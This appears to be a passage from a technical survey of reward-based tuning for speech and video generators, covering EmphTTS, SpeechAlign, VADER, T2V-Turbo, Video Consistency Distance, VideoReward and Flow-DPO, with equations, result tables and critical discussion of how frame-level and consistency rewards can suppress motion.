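Some parts of prosody can be checked automatically, although the title of Shin and colleagues' paper implies otherwise. For example, the meaning of "Your appointment is on Tuesday" depends on which word is stressed, and software can detect that word. *EmphTTS* (Li, Silas and colleagues, 2026) cites the Korean result and responds with a reward for emphasis.

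Their generator renders a whole sentence at once, so it needs to know the length in advance. A second network, the duration predictor, supplies it. For each sentence, this network proposes 16 lengths, the frozen speech model renders them all, and GRPO tunes the predictor with the reward

$$r=-3\,\mathrm{WER}+\text{voice similarity}+\text{balanced accuracy}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of stressed words that a detector labels as stressed and the share of unstressed words that it labels as unstressed. In a ten-word sentence with one stressed word, a flat reading gets nine words right, so it would score 90% on plain accuracy but scores only 50% on balanced accuracy.

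| Version | Emphasis score (F1, 0–1) | Listeners preferred EmphTTS | Listeners preferred this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech model with a simple rule for length | 0.70 | 35.5% | 32.5% |
| The same at 90% of the speed | 0.71 | 41.7% | 31.7% |
| With the duration predictor, before GRPO | 0.67 | 43.7% | 30.0% |
| EmphTTS, after GRPO | 0.75 | | |

These emphasis scores come from a different detector than the one used in the reward, so the improvement is unlikely to be an artifact of one detector. Listeners also preferred the emphasis after GRPO. But the untuned duration predictor had made the speech worse before GRPO, and the GRPO-tuned version's lead over the speech model with a simple length rule isn't statistically significant. GRPO also didn't make the speech more human-like. Compared with real recordings on a scale from −3 to 3, the speech scored −0.94 before GRPO and −0.95 after.

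EmphTTS also had little room to collapse, because GRPO could change only the length of each sentence, while the frozen speech model set the pitch. The experiment shows that emphasis can be rewarded, but not that such a reward would have kept the Korean model from becoming monotone, since tuning changed every token in that model.

Gao and colleagues applied two other rewards to the speech tokens themselves, one for readings that differed from others in the group and one for more variation in pitch. The English error rate rose from 5.28% to 5.58%, but this version did best in their subjective evaluation. Pitch variation is a crude target, since a voice can rise and fall for no reason, but rewarding it pushes against the flattening that Shin and colleagues measured.

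Cai and colleagues trained a critic instead. Listeners first ranked six speech generators reading the same sentences in the same voices, and a human recording of each sentence took the top place. The critic learned this order by comparing each reading with the human recording. It also learned to give lower scores as software shortened the pauses. Cai and colleagues then added the critic to the reward for a second stage of GRPO. Listeners rated the result substantially higher, and the error rate fell again, to 4.86%.

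A preference for pauses can lead the generator to make longer clips. Cai and colleagues therefore added a penalty for readings more than 35% longer than the human recording, and average length stayed within 6% of its starting value. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes what can happen without such a penalty. A reward model trained on experts' slow, clear speech led the generator to insert too many pauses and stretch its words. The reward model scored this speech at about 3.5 and real speech at 2.7, but older listeners gave it some of the lowest ratings in the test.

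*Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) explains that rewarding style alone makes the words less accurate, while rewarding accuracy alone tends to produce flat speech. Its method therefore gives zero reward to any reading whose character error rate exceeds a threshold, however expressive it is. Otherwise, the reward is the style score minus a penalty for errors.

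All these rewards score the reading as a whole. Rewards for correct words can be more precise, because a transcript shows where each error is. *M5-TTS* (2026) matches errors in individual characters to the slices of sound in which they occurred, and adjusts the advantage of the tokens for those slices. It still gives one score per utterance for similarity to the target voice and one for the placement of pauses. *HPRO* (2026) extends the idea to emotion, with separate rewards for short slices, words and whole sentences, and passes their gradients through the tokens as DiffRO does.

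### Better speech as the preferred example

Developers could also build preference pairs without scoring, by assuming that a human recording is better than the generator's own attempt at the same sentence. *SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) built 50,000 pairs this way, with tokens from real recordings as the preferred examples. People who compared the two sides of 100 pairs preferred the recording in 71 and the synthetic version in 8. Three rounds of DPO, each with new synthetic speech, lowered the WER from 7.2% to 6.0%. Further ordinary training on recordings raised it to 8.0%.

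Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tuned CosyVoice, an earlier version of the generator above, using audiobook recordings as the preferred examples. They compared four objectives at two values of $\beta$. The untuned model had a WER of 3.87%.

| Objective | WER at $\beta=0.1$ | WER at $\beta=0.01$ | Change in log-probability of expert speech, per token, at $\beta=0.1$ |
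|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.59% | 29.78% | −0.348 |
| WPO | 4.81% | 25.57% | −0.295 |
| APO-zero | 3.73% | 3.77% | +0.083 |
| NCA | 3.76% | 3.67% | +0.033 |

WPO is DPO with a weight on each pair. Write $s=\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ for an example's score, $s^+$ for the expert speech and $s^-$ for the generator's own. DPO and WPO use only the gap $s^+-s^-$, whereas APO-zero minimises

$$-\sigma(s^+)+\sigma(s^-),$$

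which rises whenever the expert speech becomes less likely. NCA also treats the two scores separately.

Under DPO, the log-probability of expert speech fell by 0.348 per token, and the log-probability of the generator's own speech fell by 1.448. The gap between them widened by 1.1, so the loss improved even though both had become less likely. Lowering $\beta$ makes this worse. When $\beta$ is a tenth as large, the log-probabilities must move ten times as far to produce the same scores, so the restraint on them is weaker. With this lower $\beta$, the log-probability of the generator's own speech fell by 22.3 per token.

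Vu and colleagues found that a generator's word error rate (WER) can improve when training makes expert speech less likely, and worsen when training makes it more likely. With speech from a stronger generator, Qwen3-TTS, as the preferred examples, DPO lowered the log-probability of that speech by 0.318 per token, yet WER fell from 3.87% to 3.27%. In another generator, GPT-SoVITS, APO-zero made the audiobook recordings more likely, but WER rose from 9.50% to 11.78%.

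One reason is that likelihood is measured by having the generator score each expert token given the expert's previous tokens. When it generates speech, it continues from its own tokens, including its mistakes, so the likelihood of a flawless recording gives little information about how well it recovers from them. Likelihood is also averaged over all tokens, so it may barely drop when a single bad stretch ruins a word.

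When DPO makes both the expert's speech and the generator's own speech less likely, other readings must become more likely. The likelihoods of these two clips also don't show whether those other readings are clearer than before or gibberish.

Finally, expert speech may lose its advantage before training begins, because the generator can learn from a recording only after converting it into the tokens it uses. Vu and colleagues turned these tokens back into sound and found that the audiobook recordings had largely lost their advantage in intelligibility, while the WER of Qwen3-TTS's speech rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%. SpeechAlign may have succeeded because its preferred examples were still better after conversion. Its generator had a WER of 7.2% with tokens it generated itself and 5.9% with tokens from real recordings.

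Vu and colleagues also tried starting more gently, with preferred examples that began with the expert's tokens and continued with the generator's own. With the audiobook recordings, this lowered DPO's word error rate from 4.59% to 4.26%, still worse than no tuning.

More informative comparisons may also help. *Emo-LiPO* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic speech with different strengths of emotion and ranked five clips of the same sentence: the requested strength first, then the two other strengths, a neutral reading and a different emotion. Training on these ranked lists gave a word error rate of 4.3%, compared with 12.8% for DPO on random pairs.

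*Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studies laughter, sighs and coughs, reports the most extreme failure. The original generator had a character error rate of 2.7%. DPO with real recordings as the preferred examples raised it to 93%, or to 8.7% with the ordinary training loss added. When each pair instead consisted of the best and worst of eight generated versions of a sentence, DPO alone lowered the rate from 2.7% to 2.1%.

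They chose those pairs with a recogniser that also detects laughter and other sounds, so this again rewarded correct content, and the content improved. In a listening test, eleven native speakers compared a version tuned with DPO to one given further ordinary training on recordings. The DPO version was slightly ahead on accuracy, but for overall naturalness, listeners preferred it 34.5% of the time and the other version 34.9%.

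## Image reward models applied to video frames

The first developers to tune video generators with rewards had several reward models for images but none made for video. HPSv2 was trained on about 798,000 human preference judgments of images, and PickScore on 584,000. They therefore�scored individual frames with these models and used the gradient of the score to update the video generator. InstructVideo did this in 2023, and T2V-Turbo and VADER followed in 2024.

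### How VADER works

VADER, which Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*, applies the reward-gradient method of DRaFT to video. For each prompt $c$, the generator makes a video $x_0$, and the weights move in the direction that raises its score:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta R(x_0,c),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update. There is no KL penalty, and training needs only prompts, not videos.

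To save memory, VADER sends the gradient through only the last few denoising steps, as the truncated version of DRaFT does, and treats the generator's predictions in all earlier steps as constants. Prabhudesai and colleagues sent it through only the last step.

They also decode only a few random frames of each video. If $r$ scores a single frame and the video has frames $i_1,\dots,i_N$, then

$$R(x_0,c)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}r(i_k,c)=\mathbb{E}_k\big[r(i_k,c)\big],$$

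so a random sample of frames gives the right gradient on average. This shortcut works because each frame contributes to the score separately. It would not work in general for a score that depends on how one frame follows another.

The team also used standard methods to save memory. They trained only small matrices added to the network, stored the frozen weights at lower precision, and recomputed some intermediate results instead of keeping them. Training took an average of 12 hours on two 48 GB graphics processors, and the code also runs on one with 16 GB.

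Any differentiable image model can supply the reward. In one experiment, the reward was one minus an object detector's confidence that a frame contained a book. The tuned generator replaced the books with other objects, such as a blanket or bread.

### VADER compared with DDPO and DPO

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared VADER with two image methods they adapted to video, the policy-gradient method DDPO and Diffusion-DPO. They used the same reward model to choose the preference pairs for Diffusion-DPO. Unlike VADER, neither method uses information about how each pixel affects the reward score. Larger videos have more pixels, so VADER's advantage should grow with video size. After 100 updates, VADER's lead over DDPO was larger at higher resolutions.

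| Reward | Untuned | DDPO | DPO | VADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score, training prompts | 4.61 | 4.63 | 4.71 | 7.31 |
| Aesthetic score, new prompts | 4.49 | 4.52 | 4.41 | 7.12 |
| HPSv2, new prompts | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Probability of the requested action, training prompts | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.79 |

VADER began to level off within 12 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while DDPO and DPO had hardly improved. The comparison is strong evidence that VADER trains faster, both per scored video and per hour of computing, but weaker evidence about quality, because every number in the table comes from the reward used in tuning.

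Human raters compared VADER only with the untuned generator, ModelScope. They preferred VADER for video quality in 79% of 100 responses and for match to the prompt in 61%. The 61% is not far above chance for a sample of that size. Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring frames separately could make all the frames identical or the sequence incoherent. They report that this didn't happen and credit the generator's pretraining, but they report no measurement of motion in the videos.

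### InstructVideo and T2V-Turbo

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *InstructVideo*, saved computation by adding noise to real videos from the pretraining data and having the generator restore them, instead of generating each training video from pure noise. Restoring a video took only 12 of the usual 20 denoising steps, but the method requires real videos. Their experiments used about 20 for each of 45 animal species.

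The InstructVideo experiments are also relevant to VADER's comparison. DDPO stopped improving after about 11 hours of training, while the reward-gradient methods, which had been behind until then, kept improving. On new prompts about the same animals as in training, the HPSv2 score was 0.251 for both the untuned generator and DDPO, 0.258 for DRaFT and 0.272 for InstructVideo. Two raters with research experience compared the quality of videos from InstructVideo and the untuned generator. They preferred InstructVideo's in 75.5% of comparisons and the untuned generator's in 9%.

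Yuan and colleagues found early on that scoring frames densely made motion less continuous, so they divided each 16-frame video into four segments and scored one random frame from each. Averaging the four scores equally still led to twitching shapes and jittering colours, so they weighted frame $k$ by $e^{-|k-8|}$, counting from 0. The middle frame has a weight of 1, its neighbours 0.37, and frames three places away only 0.05. In effect, the reward comes from a few frames in the middle, and the others change only because the same model generates them.

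Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *T2V-Turbo*, combined rewards with training for speed. They taught a copy of an existing generator to jump from any noise level to a finished video in a single step, a technique called consistency distillation. Since this training produces one-step videos anyway, the team could score them without sending gradients through a chain of steps. With $L_{\text{CD}}$ for the distillation loss, training minimises

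$$L=L_{\text{CD}}-\beta_{\text{img}}\sum_{m=1}^{6}r_{\text{img}}(i_m,c)-\beta_{\text{vid}}\,r_{\text{vid}}(x,c).$$

T2V-Turbo's image reward applies HPSv2.1 to six random frames. Its video reward uses a model that measures how well a whole clip matches a text, much as CLAP does for sound. On 700 prompts, people preferred T2V-Turbo's four-step videos to the original generators' 50-step videos.

### Why frame scores cannot reward motion

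Suppose a prompt asks for a dog jumping over a fence, and an image reward model gives the four frames these scores:

| Video | Frame scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Crouch, take-off, mid-air, landing | 0.30, 0.26, 0.22, 0.28 | 0.265 |
| Mid-air, landing, crouch, take-off | 0.22, 0.28, 0.30, 0.26 | 0.265 |
| Crouch, crouch, crouch, crouch | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.300 |

As with VBench's aesthetic measure, shuffling the frames doesn't change the average. An average also can't exceed its largest term:

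$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}r(i_k,c)\;\le\;\max_k r(i_k,c),$$

and repeating the best frame reaches this limit. For any moving video, there is therefore a still video that scores at least as high. Weighting the frames by position makes the score depend on order, but doesn't remove the second problem. For positive weights $w_k$, the sum $\sum_k w_k\,r(i_k,c)$ is at most $\big(\sum_k w_k\big)\max_k r(i_k,c)$, and the repeated frame again reaches the limit.

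Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in *IsoVRBench* by cutting 1,000 videos into six segments each and putting the segments in the wrong order. PickScore scored the original higher in 45% of pairs. They also made jerky versions of videos by holding frames, and PickScore scored the original higher in 54% of those pairs. People chose the original in 100% of the shuffled pairs they judged and 93% of the jerky ones. A score averaged over every frame would have tied on the shuffled pairs. PickScore rarely tied, presumably because it scored only a sample of frames, and shuffling changes which frames are in the sample. The best reward model trained on whole videos scored the original higher in only 61% of the shuffled pairs.

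The proof shows that a frame score can't favour motion, but not that tuning must remove it. That also depends on how far tuning moves the generator from what it learned in pretraining. T2V-Turbo's developers trained versions with each reward separately, starting from two generators, and measured the dynamic degree:

| Reward during distillation | ModelScope | VideoCrafter2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.1% | 42.5% |
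| image reward | 38.3% | 47.5% |
| video-text reward | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| both | 66.4% | 49.2% |

The image reward reduced movement in one generator and slightly increased it in the other. The video-text reward had the opposite effect on each, so scoring the whole clip did not by itself preserve movement. The main T2V-Turbo models used a different video-text scorer for each generator, which may explain part of the difference.

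*Reward-Forcing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator that makes a video piece by piece. It scores only the last frame, because scoring more frames encouraged static content. A still video then gets the same score as a moving one that ends on the same picture, so the reward neither discourages nor encourages motion.

### Rewarding similarity between neighbouring frames

An obvious repair is to add a reward for smooth change from frame to frame. But this makes stillness even more attractive. Let $D$ be any true distance between two frames. Then

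$$D(i_1,i_3)\le D(i_1,i_2)+D(i_2,i_3),$$

so dropping frame 2 and holding frame 1 in its place can't increase the total change along the video. Dropping more frames can only lower it further or leave it the same, and a frozen video has a total of zero.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, measured this with two common consistency scores. One shifts a frame by the estimated motion of each point and measures how much it still differs from the next frame. The other compares image features from DINO, a vision network.

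| Version of the edited video | Remaining difference (lower counts as better) | Feature similarity (higher counts as better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.2 | 0.869 |
| Every second frame, shown twice | 23.4 | 0.919 |
| Every fourth frame, shown four times | 16.1 | 0.950 |
| First frame only | 0.03 | 1.000 |

Both scores ranked a slowed or frozen version above the original for every video. People preferred the original to the version with doubled frames in 96% of votes. When the team tuned a video editor on a reward that included such consistency scores, its videos lost 61% of their motion.

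### Video Consistency Distance

In *Video Consistency Distance*, Aoshima, Shinohara and Park (2025) studied image-to-video generation, in which the user supplies the first frame. Their generators sometimes changed a person's face or clothing after that frame. Tuning on aesthetic scores, as in VADER, made this worse by changing the style of the picture. They wanted a consistency reward that tolerates natural movement.

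Their distance compares a later frame $x_i$ with the supplied image $x_1$. The early layers of an image network turn both into maps of simple features such as edges and colours. A Fourier transform then breaks each map into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The method pools all the amplitudes of a frame into one distribution, $\mathcal{A}$, and all the phases into another, $\mathcal{P}$. It measures how much each distribution must change to match that of the supplied image, using the Wasserstein distance $W$:

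$$\mathrm{VCD}(x_1,x_i)=\frac{N-i+1}{N}\Big[W\big(\mathcal{A}(x_1),\mathcal{A}(x_i)\big)+W\big(\mathcal{P}(x_1),\mathcal{P}(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

Tuning lowers this distance for randomly chosen frames, with the gradient passing through the last denoising step as in VADER.

If a whole picture shifts sideways, its amplitudes stay almost the same. The method penalizes moderate movement only slightly because it compares distributions rather than matching positions. A change of lighting or colour shows up mainly in the amplitudes, and a distorted shape mainly in the phases. The factor in front decreases over the video, which allows more change in later frames. With 51 frames, it is 0.98 for the second frame, 0.51 for the 26th and 0.02 for the last.

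However, the distance is zero if every frame equals the first, so a still video remains a perfect answer. The design makes movement cheaper but doesn't reward it. The results reflect this:

| Version | Subject matches supplied image | Subject consistency | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 94.3% | 96.3% | 26.6% |
| Open-Sora, tuned on V-JEPA | 92.8% | 93.8% | 29.9% |
| Open-Sora, tuned on VCD | 95.2% | 97.9% | 17.6% |
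| Wan | 97.9% | 96.4% | 43.8% |
| Wan, tuned on V-JEPA | 97.9% | 96.4% | 44.5% |
| Wan, tuned on VCD | 98.2% | 97.1% | 39.3% |

Consistency improved, but the dynamic degree fell by a third for Open-Sora and a tenth for Wan. Some of the lost movement may have been distortion, which also registers as motion. But Open-Sora's score for following requests for camera movement also fell, from 33.8% to 24.6%, so it lost some movement that users had asked for.

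Fifteen people compared videos from the tuned and original versions of Open-Sora. On one of the three test sets, they found the tuned model's videos more consistent with the supplied image in 33% of comparisons and the original's in 9%, with the rest tied. They also rated the tuned model's motion as natural at least as often as the original's, though this rating did not measure the amount of motion.

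Open-Sora's dynamic degree, a measure of movement, dropped to 0% when Aoshima and colleagues replaced the Wasserstein distance with a squared-error type of distance, and to 2.1% when they kept the Wasserstein distance but left out the Fourier transform. They had added the time-dependent factor to prevent still videos, but removing it slightly raised a learned score for movement and lowered the scores for quality and consistency. The tolerance for motion therefore seems to come mostly from comparing distributions of frequencies.

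### Other temporal rewards

V-JEPA, the alternative in the table, is a network trained to predict hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. Prabhudesai and colleagues used its prediction accuracy as a reward to make longer videos. They generated three clips in a row with an image-to-video generator, starting each new clip from the last frame of the previous one. Without tuning, errors accumulated and a teddy bear lost its shape. Tuning fixed this in their examples. However, Aoshima and colleagues found that V-JEPA made Open-Sora less consistent and hardly changed Wan.

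The VADER experiments also used a reward from an action classifier that takes the whole video as input. For the prompt "a person eating donuts", the classifier often mislabelled the untuned generator's videos as baking cookies. The tuned generator made the face clearer and added coloured sprinkles to the donut, which raised the reward. Neither change involves movement, so a classifier that sees every frame can still reward details visible in a single frame.

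Optical flow, the estimate of movement behind the dynamic degree, allows a direct reward for motion. Pu and Kong (2026), in *NoisEasier*, used

$$R_{\text{motion}}=\tanh\big(\text{mean}\,\|F_t-\bar f_t\|_1\big)+\lambda\Big(1-\tanh\big(\text{mean}\,\|F_{t+1}-F_t\|_1\big)\Big),$$

where $F_t$ is the flow from frame $t$ to the next, $\bar f_t$ is its average over the picture and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Subtracting the average removes most camera movement, so the first term rewards things that move within the scene. The second term penalises sudden changes in the flow. Pu and Kong used each reward to adjust the noise from which T2V-Turbo generates a video, leaving its weights alone:

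| Reward | Dynamic degree | Several requested objects present |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 54.5% |
| HPSv2 on frames | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| ImageReward on frames | 61.1% | 73.8% |
| ViCLIP, a video-text model | 63.9% | 68.1% |
| optical flow | 85.6% | 47.7% |
| all four, with added checks against altered prompts | 71.4% | 76.6% |

All three text-matching rewards reduced movement, including the one that takes video as input. The flow reward increased movement but made the videos match their prompts less well. Part of its gain in dynamic degree is expected, because the reward and the benchmark rely on the same kind of estimate. When Pu and Kong tuned the generator's weights on the mixed rewards instead, the dynamic degree rose to 74.7%, although they trained and tested on the same prompts.

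*SHIFT* (2026) and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) also add flow rewards to counter the loss of motion. However, more motion isn't always better. In the video-editing work, Li and colleagues trained a reward model on the differences between successive frames to score moving videos above slowed ones. Without randomly shaken videos as bad examples in its training, the model scored the real video above a shaken one only 53% of the time.

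A flow reward also doesn't measure whether the requested event takes place. Pu and Kong asked for a melting ice cube, and even with all the rewards combined, the video showed a convincing cube that never turned into water.

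## VideoReward: a reward model from 182,000 human comparisons of videos

Single-frame scores and movement estimates each cover only part of what people want from a video. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a reward model, VideoReward, on people's judgments of whole videos. Many later papers call it VideoAlign. Many of the researchers work on Kling, the video generator of the Chinese company Kuaishou. They also adapted DPO to flow models and used VideoReward to tune such a model.

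### Three judgments for every pair

The Kling team collected 16,000 prompts and used 12 generators to make 108,000 videos from them, each three to six seconds long. The team then paired videos made by different generators from the same prompt, which gave 182,000 comparisons. Six generators released from March 2024 onwards made about 82% of the clips in these pairs, so the labels mostly cover the output of generators that were recent at the time.

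Professional annotators compared each pair of videos separately on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, and could call a tie on any of them. Visual quality covers what a still frame can show, such as sharpness and detail. Motion quality covers stability, natural movement and the amount of movement. The guidelines told annotators to avoid rewarding still scenes, but annotators often favour slow videos anyway. A sharp, smoothly moving video of the wrong animal can win on visual and motion quality but lose on text alignment, which a single overall choice would hide.

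Three people judged each pair, and another reviewer settled disagreements. If clips average five seconds, three people would need about 1,500 hours in total to watch every pair once. That is less than half the time MusicRL's users spent listening, but the Kling team had to hire its annotators.

### Comparisons, ties and the place of the prompt

VideoReward is Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, with an added layer that outputs scores. It takes two frames per second of video as input. The team tested the model's design choices on newly labelled pairs of videos. The first two columns of results leave out pairs that annotators called a tie.

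| Version | Overall | Motion | Visual quality, ties included | Motion, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1-to-5 scores | 70.2% | 65.6% | 54.2% | 61.2% |
| Trained on comparisons | 72.6% | 73.5% | 52.3% | 59.4% |
| Comparisons, with a term for ties | 73.4% | 72.4% | 60.5% | 64.6% |
| The same, with quality scored before the prompt | 73.6% | 74.7% | 59.7% | 66.0% |

The same annotators had also scored every video from 1 to 5, so the team could test whether scores or comparisons trained a better reward model. Comparisons did better at every amount of training data the team tried, and the gain was largest for motion, at almost 8 points. Liu and colleagues explain that annotators comparing two videos can notice slight differences even when both would get the same score.

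The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula has no place for a tie, and the version trained with it often gave tied videos clearly different scores. Ties were common. With ties included, a random scorer gets 59% on motion, because the test chooses the most favourable threshold for calling a tie and about 59% of the pairs are ties. The team therefore used an extension of the formula from 1967. With $\kappa>1$ setting how common ties are, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two scores,

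$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\kappa e^{r_B}},\qquad P(B\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\kappa e^{r_A}},$$

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\kappa^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\kappa e^{r_B})(e^{r_B}+\kappa e^{r_A})}.$$

In the first fraction, the paper puts $\kappa$ next to the wrong score. In the form given here, the three probabilities add up to 1, and setting $\kappa=1$ gives the ordinary formula.

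With $\kappa$ set to 5, two videos with equal scores tie 67% of the time, and each wins 17%. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins 35% of the time, ties 58% and loses 7%. If it scores 3 points higher, it wins 80% of the time. Ties are most likely when the scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together. Accuracy on pairs with a winner barely changed, but accuracy with ties included rose by 8 percentage points for visual quality and 5 for motion.

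The last change keeps the prompt from affecting the scores for visual and motion quality, which should depend only on the video. If a model reads both the video and the prompt before producing all three scores, the same video can get a different visual score when the prompt changes. Qwen2-VL processes its input in order, and each position can draw only on what came before it, so the team placed the markers for visual and motion quality between the video and the prompt, and the marker for text alignment after the prompt. Each score comes from the model's internal state at its marker.

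This raised accuracy on motion and slightly lowered it on visual quality, so the main benefit is consistency. It also means that two of the three scores do not depend on the prompt, so a generator can get full marks on both with a good-looking video that doesn't match the prompt.

### Accuracy on older and newer videos

The team built its main test, VideoGen-RewardBench, with 26,457 human comparisons of videos from 12 recent generators. It also used GenAI-Bench, whose clips last about two seconds and come mostly from older generators. It compared VideoReward with two earlier video reward models, VideoScore and VisionReward. VideoScore learned to predict people's ratings of clips that lasted one to three seconds and came mostly from early generators. VisionReward answers 64 yes-or-no questions about a video and takes a weighted average of the answers. Li and colleagues later repeated the tests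 for their work on IsoVRBench. The table leaves out ties.

| Reward model | Older videos | Newer videos | Older videos, retest | Newer videos, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% | 70.4% | 61.1% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% | 69.9% | 73.2% |

In the Kling team's test, VideoScore did well on older videos but no better than chance on newer ones, and it fell to 61% in the retest. Liu and colleagues attribute such drops to out-of-date labels. Labels on early videos largely reflect glitches that newer generators have mostly overcome, and contain little about fine detail or longer movements. VideoScore's training on ratings instead of comparisons can't explain a fall to chance, since the Kling team's own version trained on ratings reached 70.2%.

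VideoReward is also poorly matched to the older clips. The team used only its text-alignment score on them, because the team had trained the visual and motion scores on videos that looked and moved very differently.

VideoReward's labels may also be going out of date. On VBench-2.0, a newer benchmark, people preferred Sora's video in 62% of the comparisons that included it, but VideoReward's scores imply 48%. VideoReward also underrated HunyuanVideo and overrated Kling. Its training data included earlier versions of Kling but not Sora or HunyuanVideo, so Li and colleagues suspect that it learned a ranking of generators in training and still applies it. However, it also overrated CogVideo, which is not on the Kling team's list of training generators. With only four generators, the pattern could be a coincidence.

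A reward model can inflate its score on VideoGen-RewardBench by recognising which generator made each video. A rule that uses only the names of the two generators picks the preferred video 77.4% of the time, more often than VideoReward does. Recognising generators doesn't help when every candidate comes from the generator being tuned. The IsoVRBench results more relevant to tuning are therefore those for the five kinds of altered video in which both videos in a pair come from the same generator. VideoReward averaged 74% on these, and none of the other eight reward models exceeded 65%.

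Even so, VideoReward ranked the original video above its shuffled version only 61% of the time. It uses only ten frames of a five-second clip. At the best frame count Li and colleagues tried, accuracy rose from 72% to 82% on jerky clips, but only from 61% to 66% on shuffled ones. Extra frames help much more with detecting repeated pictures than with detecting events in the wrong order.

### From Diffusion-DPO to Flow-DPO

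To adapt Diffusion-DPO to flow models, the Kling team worked out how an error in predicted noise relates to an error in predicted velocity. For a clip $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$, a flow model uses

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon,\qquad v=x_0-\epsilon.$$

Replacing $x_0$ with $v+\epsilon$ gives $x_t=\epsilon+(1-t)v$, and so

$$\epsilon=x_t-(1-t)\,v.$$

Any predicted velocity $v_\theta$ therefore implies a predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta=x_t-(1-t)v_\theta$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $x_t$, and squaring gives

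$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2=(1-t)^2\,\|v-v_\theta\|^2.$$

Write $d_\theta(x)$ for the generator's squared velocity error on a noised copy of clip $x$ and $d_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the reference model's. Diffusion-DPO then becomes

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta(1-t)^2}{2}\big[(d_\theta(x^+)-d_{\text{ref}}(x^+))-(d_\theta(x^-)-d_{\text{ref}}(x^-))\big]\Big).$$

The factor $(1-t)^2$ is 0.81 at $t=0.1$, when the clip is nearly clean, and 0.01 at $t=0.9$, when it is nearly all noise. The loss levels off once the bracket times this factor is large enough, so the bracket must be 81 times as large at $t=0.9$ as at $t=0.1$ to reach the same loss. In effect, almost nothing keeps the generator near the reference model at high noise. Liu and colleagues argue that the generator then over-optimises there, which leads to reward hacking.

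The paper replaces the factor with 1, so the weight is $\beta/2$ at every noise level, and recommends this version as Flow-DPO. It cites a precedent from the early diffusion models, whose developers got better samples by dropping a similar weighting from the training loss. This explanation is incomplete, because the factor also makes updates at high noise very small at the start of training. The main evidence for the constant weight is the paper's results.

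### Flow-DPO against simpler methods

The team tuned an in-house flow model with one billion parameters. To label the training pairs, it averaged VideoReward's three scores for each video and marked the one with the higher average as preferred. It then compared both versions of Flow-DPO with two simpler methods.

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred videos and trains the generator to imitate them. Reward-weighted regression follows from the formula for the ideal tuned generator $p^*$. Ordinary training approximates it if each clip's loss is weighted by the clip's exponentiated score:

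$$L_{\text{RWR}}=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r(x_0,c)}\,\|v-v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\big].$$

Every weight is positive, so the generator still learns to imitate poor clips, but less strongly than good ones. Unlike DPO, neither simpler method pushes the generator away from the rejected video.

Each win rate in the table is the share of VideoGen-Eval prompts for which VideoReward scored the tuned generator's video higher than the untuned generator's.

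| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.3 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 59% | 70% | 48% | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO with $(1-t)^2$ | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.9 |
| Flow-DPO with a constant | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.4 |

With the factor, the generator's visual and motion scores rose sharply, but it won only 28% of comparisons on text alignment. The constant version improved motion less but won 68% on text alignment. The two simpler methods changed the generator less, and both lowered its VBench total.

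The collapse in text alignment is unsurprising because two of the three scores in the reward ignore the prompt, so the average can rise even as the video matches the prompt less closely. When the team used text alignment alone as the reward, the version with the factor won 56% on the same prompts, compared with 65% for the constant version. The factor therefore seems to do most harm when the generator can trade text alignment for the other two scores.

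The team deliberately used VideoReward both to label the training pairs and to score the results. Treating it as a stand-in for human taste let them compare the methods on equal terms. The win rates are therefore a fair test of how well each method optimises a given score, but weak evidence that people would like the videos more.

The results on VBench were more modest. The constant version's score for matching the prompt rose from 78.5 to 80.3, but its quality score fell from 84.4 to 84.2. VideoReward scored the same generator higher on visual quality in 91% of comparisons on VideoGen-Eval and 93% on VBench's prompts.

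Liu and colleagues also had people compare the constant version with the untuned generator, using the same random seeds for both. Two annotators reviewed each VideoGen-Eval sample, and a third resolved disagreements. The team reports that the annotators' judgments confirmed the improvement. This is better evidence than the win rates, but it covers only one tuned version, so the ranking of the four methods still depends on VideoReward and VBench.

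### Long training and remaining reward hacking

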